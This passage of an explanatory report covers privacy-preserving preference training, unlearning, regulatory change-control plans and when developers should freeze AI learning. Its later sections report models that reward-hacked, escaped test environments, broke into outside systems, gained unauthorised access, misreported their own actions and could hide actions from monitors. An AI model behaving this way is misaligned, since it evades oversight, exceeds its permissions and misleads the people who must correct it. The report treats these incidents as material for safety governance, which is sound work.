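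DP-SGD takes a lot of time and memory for large models. The noise affects every weight the developer trains, and the software has to handle each example's gradient separately. When Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD on a model with 3 billion weights, training took six times as long as ordinary DPO. Larger models ran out of memory.

Reusing the same data also weakens privacy. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons add up, so three passes with $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 3. More careful accounting can lower this figure, but an assistant that trains on a person's old chats in every update keeps weakening that person's privacy.

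### Protecting a user instead of a message

The definition depends on what counts as one record. If each message has its own guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, a user who sent 200 messages may have a combined guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 200$, which provides practically no protection. Someone who mentions an illness in dozens of chats needs protection for all of them together.

The developer can combine everything from one user into a single contribution and clip that. But the noise is then averaged over users rather than messages, and because there are far fewer users, it distorts the result more. A million messages from 5,000 people provide only 5,000 contributions. The same limit also applies to every user's influence, even if one of them carefully corrects the assistant 200 times. If those corrections are good, the model learns less from them than it could, but the limit also restricts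 an attacker with one account.

Federated learning suits this kind of protection because each phone already sends one combined change per round. In 2023, Google's researchers reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees. They had trained more than 20 models with this protection, and two of those also used secure aggregation.

Even user-level protection for someone's account doesn't cover what other people write about them. For example, if a man asks an assistant how to support his sister during a manic episode, the information about her illness is in the data from his account.

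### What privacy costs preference training

Jiang and colleagues found that a model learned little when trained with DP-SGD. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, scored the answer people chose higher than the alternative after training on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training | What it protects | $\varepsilon$ | Correct |
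|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | None | 64.8% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | The whole example | 16 | 55% |
| DPO on randomised choices | The choice only | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | The choice only | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | The choice only | 0.5 | 59.4% |

PrivDPO needs only one random number per example to hide which of two answers a person chose, because both possible choices give DPO gradients along the same line. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, let $v$ be the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities, and let $\psi$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The DPO gradient is $-\beta\psi v$. If the person had chosen the other answer, it would be $\beta(1-\psi)v$. Both are multiples of $v$, which depends only on the text.

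PrivDPO multiplies each example's loss by a random weight. Slightly more than half the time, the weight pushes the model in the right direction harder than usual, and otherwise it pushes the model the wrong way. The weight averages 1, so the errors tend to cancel over many examples. Simply flipping some of the choices, as in randomised response, leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove.

The training before DPO must protect the choices too. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers first, which would reveal the choices, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned equally on both answers in each pair. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, their attacker gained less than one percentage point from the training data, compared with 7.4 to 9.8 points after ordinary DPO.

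The loss in quality at $\varepsilon = 1$ was close to the variation between repeated runs. The loss was clearer at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and depended on the model. GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's answers to ordinary DPO's 48.7% of the time for Qwen, but only 40.2% and 42.7% of the time for two other models.

These results don't carry over well to chats. Jiang and colleagues assume that the prompts and answers are public, which fits summaries of Reddit posts but not private questions about lithium. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) instead aims to protect the prompt, the answers and the choice together. PrivDPO also protects single choices, and the paper leaves protection for whole users to future work.

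Other studies of full protection report mixed results. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), GPT-2 Medium learned to write positive reviews. Its performance improved as epsilon rose to 4, then levelled off below what ordinary training achieved.

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) recommend an epsilon between 2 and 5. With their preferred version of private DPO, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 1.60 at $\varepsilon = 0$, which allows no learning from the data, 1.49 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 1.88 at $\varepsilon = 3$, and 1.87 without privacy. A reward model calculated these scores from 300 prompts. The higher score at $\varepsilon = 0$ than at $\varepsilon = 1$ suggests that small differences between scores mean little.

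### Removing data from a trained model

The surest way to remove a user's data from a model is to delete the data and retrain. This doesn't necessarily mean repeating pretraining, since the developer can return to the last checkpoint from before the user's chats entered training and repeat every later update without them. That may be manageable for one erasure request a year, but not for thousands a week.

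Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. A common approach raises the model's error on the examples it should forget while keeping the error low on others. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

The model retains the material if $\lambda$ is too low, and may lose related knowledge that it should keep if $\lambda$ is too high.

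*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls retraining the gold standard for judging unlearning, because an unlearned model should resemble one trained without the deleted data. The TOFU benchmark makes this comparison possible by training models on information about invented authors, which can't have been in their pretraining data. Developers can also use membership inference to test whether the model's outputs still indicate that it was trained on the deleted examples.

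The hardest test of unlearning is relearning, in which researchers train the model a little more and see whether the removed material returns. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the new training data doesn't directly contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model recovers those answers, unlearning had only hidden them. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even loosely related data can bring the material back, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says studies consistently show that relearning can restore a significant part of it.

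This matters especially for an assistant that keeps learning, because each ordinary update is further training, often on similar subjects, and could restore what the developer removed. The developer would have to repeat the removal test after every update.

Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of the five topics it had unlearned, then tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a separate relearning test, the score for an older method designed to prevent relearning rose to 58%.

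*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) checks whether unlearning damages nearby knowledge that the model should keep, such as the answers to safe microbiology questions, and whether jailbreaks recover the forbidden material. General benchmarks can miss both problems. The paper's tests concern hazardous knowledge, so they don't show how well unlearning would work on one user's chats, where the model may have learned a detail from a single sentence.

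OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says users can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. An output filter could remove that data without changing the models' weights.

Deleting a memory entry is much simpler because the text was never in the weights, but the developer also has to delete any copies or summaries made from it.

A personal adapter is nearly as easy to remove, because training it doesn't change the model's shared weights. If a design office shares an adapter and one employee wants her corrections removed, the office has to retrain the adapter without them, but that takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. Neither deletion removes what the shared weights have learned if the developer also trained them on the same chats.

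## Rules for systems that keep learning after approval

Retraining a model produces a different model, whether the developer is removing one user's chats or adding a million new corrections. This is a problem for a regulator that approved the product after seeing tests of only one version. If a review took six months, a model updated every five hours, as Cursor has updated Composer, could go through about 870 versions before the review ended.

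Medical regulators have developed a process in which a manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the first version, and the regulator reviews both. This is a compromise between requiring a new review for every update, which would stop most updates, and letting developers change anything, which would make the first approval nearly meaningless.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output later. The algorithm first learns from new data, and the update happens when the new version goes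 into use. A manufacturer can test the new version between the learning and update stages.

These definitions suit software that classifies X-rays better than they suit an AI assistant. An assistant usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the same question without having learned anything. An assistant with a memory can also change its answers while its weights stay fixed. Whether such an assistant is locked depends on whether the stored text counts as part of the input or part of the algorithm.

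The FDA sorts changes into three types. A change in performance might make software better at finding tumours in the same kind of scan. A change in inputs might let it read scans from another manufacturer's machine. A change in intended use might extend it from adults to children, or from helping a doctor with a diagnosis to making one.

### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, or PCCPs. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. One hypothetical example in the guidance is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when an AI model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false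 alarms.

**The description of modifications** lists a few specific changes. For the monitor, the change would be to reduce false alarms while keeping the share of unstable patients detected within a fixed margin of the original device's. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether a person or the software will release them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

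**The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version to guard against bio-creep, in which small declines accumulate over successive updates. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it, though it may repeat the test if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the device afterwards.

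**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a good argument for assessing changes together, because it combined changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests.

The FDA's other hypothetical examples help to show where a plan stops.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new review |
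|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different standard |

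The monitor that predicts instability is a better product and its alarms are as accurate as before, but it still needs a new review because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The ventilator software's plan allowed the retraining, and the software fails only because the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed method for establishing the right answers.

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer has to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally put the device on the market illegally, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

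A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says only that it will consider such plans. It suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go and advises manufacturers to discuss these plans with it before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model without restriction.

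### Changes the FDA has authorised

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has retrained it under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version, which is also locked, had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the new version had to do no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

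Some plans allow deeper changes. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes one for Clarius OB AI, a pregnancy ultrasound software product. The plan has four authorised modifications, including changes to the model's architecture and training.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found a predetermined change control plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 72% of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users.

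*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher figure, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%). Those 28 would be nearly two-thirds of the plans that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the two studies probably selected or counted devices differently. Most devices in both studies had no plan.

There seems to be no well-known example of an authorised device that keeps learning on its own while in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, a later paper, says they are still "generally locked", although the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026. There may be exceptions, but the plans have so far mainly helped manufacturers replace one fixed version with another.

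According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator does not allow learning in use and requires devices to stay locked. It normally treats any change of algorithm as a major change. Retraining on new data also counts as major if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant.

Comparing each new version with the registered one stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, but whether a difference is statistically significant depends on the number of test cases. Suppose a device is right 90% of the time, and the manufacturer tests each version on a separate set of cases. With 500 cases per version, a difference has to reach about 3.7 percentage points to be significant. With 50,000, about 0.37 points is enough. A manufacturer that tests on more cases is therefore more likely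 to need a new review for the same change.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

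Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

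This works much like an FDA plan but is less precise. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. "Monthly retraining on user corrections, with accuracy of at least 90%" might be enough, or an assessor might want limits for each group of users. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also has no exact match in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update under two tests.

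Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operation. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires measures to counter it. For example, a hiring tool might rank graduates of one university highly, so that recruiters interview more of them. The tool might then learn from those interviews that good candidates come from that university.

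The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and emergency patient triage. For AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by its date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives its provider a reason to avoid such changes.

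Medical device law can also discourage continuous learning. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says manufacturers often sell a static model to avoid the cost and paperwork of a new assessment, even though the model's accuracy may decline as patients and clinical practice change. The proposal would add change control plans to the regulation, but these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying for approval. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged software releases, with rules set in advance for stopping or rolling back an update.

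### When an updated general-purpose model counts as new

An ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT isn't usually a high-risk system, so Article 15 doesn't cover it. The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such assistants. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Any later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so updates don't create a new one. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations.

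Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model itself if its training uses more than a third of the original computation. Few companies that fine-tune on user feedback will come close. A common estimate of the computation $C$ needed to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the one-third threshold is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens of corrections takes about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$. Even if the regulator added all the updates together, a company that fine-tuned the model this way every month would need more than 40,000 years to reach the threshold.

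Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models uses a more relevant test. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update a model's risk report when they have reason to think a change has seriously undermined the case that the model is safe.

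California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model meets it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach.

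Frequent small updates can each stay below California's threshold, even if they add up to a large change, if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Comparing every update with the version in the last published report would prevent this.

### A plan for sorting patients' messages

Suppose a hospital receives 20,000 messages a month from adult patients, of which 400 are urgent. An AI assistant marks each message urgent or routine, and nurses start with the ones it marks urgent. The assistant runs on a fixed language model with an adapter that the hospital's supplier retunes every month on clinicians' corrections.

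The FDA doesn't regulate software for administrative support, so an assistant that only sent billing questions to the billing office wouldn't need approval. Deciding which patient messages a nurse reads first, such as those reporting chest pain, is much closer to a medical purpose. This section assumes that the FDA treats the assistant as a device.

The clinicians' corrections are a biased sample. Suppose the first version finds 380 of the 400 urgent messages and also marks 600 routine ones as urgent. Nurses see those 600 false alarms at once and correct them all. The 20 missed messages are among about 19,000 marked routine, which are read later, and perhaps only five get corrected. The assistant has made 30 false alarms for every missed emergency, but the corrections contain 120 false alarms for every missed emergency. A version trained on these corrections without adjustment will tend to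 mark fewer messages urgent and miss more emergencies, few of which will be corrected.

Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop. To counter it, clinicians could review a random tenth of the messages marked routine each month. They would find about two missed emergencies, and the supplier could count each one ten times in training. Such a small count would vary a lot from month to month, so the supplier should combine several months.

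The supplier also has to test each version. The plan might promise that no version will find fewer urgent messages than the original by more than 1 percentage point, or four messages a month. If the two versions disagree on 2% of urgent messages, a test that an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing needs about

$$n = \frac{6.2 \times 0.02}{0.01^2} = 1{,}240$$

urgent messages, which is more than three months' supply. Since the test has to include emergencies that the assistant missed, clinicians would need to read about 62,000 messages to find them. Few hospitals could do that for every monthly release.

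With a margin of 2 points, 310 urgent messages would be enough, but the plan would then allow missed emergencies to rise from 20 a month to 28. A more realistic option is to build the larger test set once, keep it hidden from the developers and replace part of it regularly. The supplier would have to limit what it learns from repeated tests, which the FDA asks manufacturers to address. Small groups would still be hard to check. If 5% of urgent messages are in Spanish, the set contains only 62 of them, which is enough to rule out a loss of about 4.5 points but not a loss of 1 point.

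The plan could then read as follows.

| | The plan allows | The plan forbids | A new review is necessary for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Monthly retuning of the adapter on corrections that a second clinician has confirmed | Training on messages from the test set | A different base model, or training on patients' reactions |
| Release | A version that stays within the 1-point margin and raises no more false alarms than the latest version | Release after a failed test or without a person's approval | A wider margin, or a different way of deciding which messages were urgent |
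| Messages | New wording and new complaints from adults at the same hospital | Messages that a patient has validly asked the hospital not to use | Children's messages or photographs |
| Use | Changing the order in which nurses read messages | Hiding or closing a message | Replying to patients or telling them they can wait |

In the EU, the provider could put the same limits in its technical documentation. Monthly retuning within those limits should then not count as a substantial modification, but using the assistant to reply to patients would, because that changes its purpose.

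The base model may be the hardest part of the plan to keep unchanged. Clarius's plan shows that the FDA can authorise changes to a model's architecture in advance, but the assistant's supplier can't describe or test a language model that doesn't exist yet. If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may change or retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The assistant's supplier would need a contract that fixes the model version and gives enough notice to complete a new review before the old model is retired.

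## When to freeze learning and what justifies it

A change control plan lists the updates a manufacturer may make, but someone still has to decide when to stop updating. Most assistants have no such plan, so the developer or operator makes that decision alone. Either can freeze one part of the learning process and leave the rest running.

### What a freeze can stop

Suppose a bank's support assistant starts telling customers that the bank will refund the £10 fee for a replacement card. This is false, but customers who read it click thumbs-up, and the bank trains the assistant on their ratings.

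If the bank stops collecting ratings, the assistant will keep making the promise, because training has already changed its weights. The bank would also miss ratings that could help explain the fault, and it couldn't recover them later. Stopping collection makes most sense when the bank may have no right to the data.

If the bank stops updating the weights, training won't make the fault worse, but the bank has to restore an earlier checkpoint to remove the fault. It can keep collecting ratings during the freeze. If all the rated answers come from one checkpoint, the ratings are on-policy for the first update after the freeze.

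Freezing the weights doesn't freeze memory. If the assistant has saved "card fee will be refunded" in a customer's memory, stopping it from writing new memories won't remove that entry. The bank has to delete it or stop the assistant from reading it.

The bank should freeze the assistant and repair the judge that selects what the assistant learns from. Freezing only the judge while the assistant keeps learning, as Kongsilp did, would be the wrong choice here because the judge let the false promises through.

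A freeze stops updates from reaching customers, which a customer's opt-out doesn't do. A researcher who needs the same model throughout a six-month study therefore needs a freeze. A freeze doesn't protect anyone's privacy, though, because the bank may store conversations and train on them after the freeze ends.

A developer can also stop people from using a model, whether or not it is learning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

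### The burden of proof

If learning is the default, the developer needs a reason to freeze the model. The argument for this default is that a fixed model repeats its mistakes and becomes outdated as the world changes. For example, Zillow, an American property company, overpaid for houses because it hadn't adjusted its pricing algorithm to changing market conditions.

Hospitals have a similar problem when their patients or treatments change. Sharon Davis and colleagues reported in 2017 that models predicting kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals still ranked patients by risk about as well after several years as before. But the models increasingly overestimated the risk, which a hospital would have missed if it checked only the ranking.

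If a fixed model is the default, the developer needs a reason for each update. The argument for this default is that test results and users' habits apply only to the version they were based on. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. For example, a nurse might learn that an assistant overreacts to rashes, and so read those messages last even when it marks them urgent. If an update fixes the overreaction and nobody tells her, her habit becomes dangerous because she will still read those messages last when they really are urgent.

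Retraining can also make the model itself worse. In simulations based on intensive-care records, Akhil Vaid and colleagues found in 2023 that models lost accuracy when trained on data from patients whose care an earlier model had influenced. This happens because a risk score that prompts treatment changes the outcomes used to train the next one, as *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (2021) explains.

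Suppose 1,000 patients share a warning sign, and 300 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags anyone whose risk is above 20%, doctors treat all 1,000, and only 100 deteriorate. A new model trained on the resulting records learns that the sign carries a risk of 10%. It doesn't flag patients with the sign, so doctors stop treating them, and 300 in every 1,000 deteriorate. Testing the new model on other records from the same period wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records also show a risk of 10%.

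An assistant could fail in the same way. If its warning about a confusing bank fee works well, customers stop complaining about the fee, and the next version learns from feedback with no evidence that the warning is needed.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, ask whether regulators should authorise only the version they reviewed or an algorithm that can keep learning. They advise prioritising the monitoring of risks. In a passage quoted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warn that small changes to a model or new kinds of data can cause serious mistakes. Locking the model prevents mistakes caused by changes to it, but not those caused by new kinds of data.

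The clinical studies support that advice better than they support either default, since both fixed and retrained models declined. The choice depends on how quickly a fixed model becomes outdated and how reliably the developer would notice a bad update. Freezing the weights has fewer drawbacks for an assistant than for a clinical risk score, because the operator can add new facts to the system prompt. However, a new prompt is less likely to correct bad behavior such as flattery.

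### Evidence for different grounds

The best evidence that training caused a harmful change comes from comparing the same model with and without the suspected training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a test. The company trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with scored attempts), all of which allowed the model to earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model didn't misbehave to the same degree.

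A developer can act on less evidence if stopping would lose little time or work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but that would have been enough to justify delaying it a few days.

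To justify a freeze for suspected poisoning, the developer needs to show a pattern across accounts and, if possible, that a model trained without the suspicious ratings behaves differently. It should keep those ratings as evidence but exclude them from training. The freeze should cover as little as possible, because otherwise an attacker could stop all learning by sending a burst of obviously false ratings. If the burst concerns one company's products, the developer can pause learning from feedback on those products and continue with the rest.

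To justify a freeze over unlawful data, the developer has to know which records it had no right to use and which checkpoints were trained on them. It doesn't have to show that answers got worse, and better test scores aren't a defence. Unlawful data is the clearest case for stopping collection as well as training, at least for the records concerned.

When an update fails its release gate, the developer has enough evidence to block that update. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base, so it rejected one version without freezing the whole line.

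A single failure is weak evidence of a fault in the training process. If a gate passes an equally good update 80% of the time, one in five such updates will fail by chance. Three independent failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time, so they are a good reason to stop and look for a fault in the process.

The need for reproducible results can justify a freeze even when the assistant has no fault. Suppose a university uses an assistant to mark 2,000 essays over three weeks. To justify a freeze, it only has to show that an update could change the mark an essay receives. It needs to freeze the weights, the memory and the system prompt, and it knows in advance when the freeze can end. Because the assistant chooses its words partly at random, the university may also need to have it mark each essay several times.

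### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. The pauses concerned reinforcement learning in general, not just learning from user feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Neither company blamed its users' ratings.

In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the longer pause that followed, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how the pause ended. In the same month, Anthropic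 found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Faulty environments arrived faster than staff could check them | Repair and fresh certification of each faulty environment |
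| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model could be dangerously good at hacking | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Unauthorised access by its models | A new real-time detector, and manual review of some environments |
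| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Escape tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The pauses were only partial. During OpenAI's summer pause, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune. The cost was still considerable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably took $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

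Anthropic disagreed about how much had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. It still paused the riskier environments. During its April freeze, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but it admits that human reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary.

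OpenAI's September pause had the most concrete test for resuming. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It resumed training on October 1, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a lower standard than finding no route at all.

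Outsiders can't fully check these claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

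The September incident happened only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company had met its own conditions for resuming, but those conditions hadn't ruled out a configuration error. Developers who train on user feedback have a harder problem, because a model that has learned to flatter people doesn't trigger an alarm the way an unexpected internet connection does.

Developers can delay training for reasons other than an incident. Anthropic later put off pretraining new frontier models for six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

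### Safety cases before further training

On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says each document would ideally be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, to training, but calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

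The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes guidelines under which the training team makes its case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

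IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to write training data or grade other models. Such tracing matters for learning from feedback because a faulty judge model can pass on its faults even after its own training has stopped.

The main weakness is that the reviewers work for the company and may include the leaders responsible for a run. Individual vetoes help, since the head of safety can stop a run that everyone else wants. OpenAI would also give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case.

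By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. InfoCom reports a later proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

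A team can't write a dissenting report every five hours, so a product that learns as often as Composer would need one safety case for the whole update process. The team would have to specify which kinds of feedback and updates the case covers, and what would invalidate it.

### What a justification should contain

The table lists seven parts of a sound justification for a freeze. It combines ideas from the cases and proposals above and is not an established standard. The last column applies the seven parts to the bank at an earlier point, when staff have noticed false refund promises but don't know whether training caused them.

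| Part | What to specify | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or measurement that prompted the freeze | Staff find several false refund promises in one week |
| Scope | Which parts stop and which continue | Weight updates and new memories about fees stop; collection of ratings continues |
| Evidence | What supports the suspicion, and what else could explain it | Customers liked the promises, but a confusing page in the fee guide could also be the cause |
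| Cost of stopping | What users lose while learning is off | Up to 2,000 wrong answers that good updates would have prevented |
| Duration | When the freeze ends or comes up for review | A review after four weeks, when customers have received their monthly statements |
| Test for resuming | A result that would show the problem is gone | No false promises in 300 randomly chosen lessons about fees |
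| Person responsible | Who can stop learning and who can restart it | The head of customer service can stop it; restarting also needs an independent reviewer |

If the bank finds no false promises in 300 lessons, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such lessons contain one. Others can check this result much more easily than a statement such as "the team is satisfied with the fix".

A longer or more disruptive freeze should require more evidence. When OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That standard is reasonable for a short pause, but a pause of several months would need evidence of an actual fault.

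### Should the bank stop its updates?

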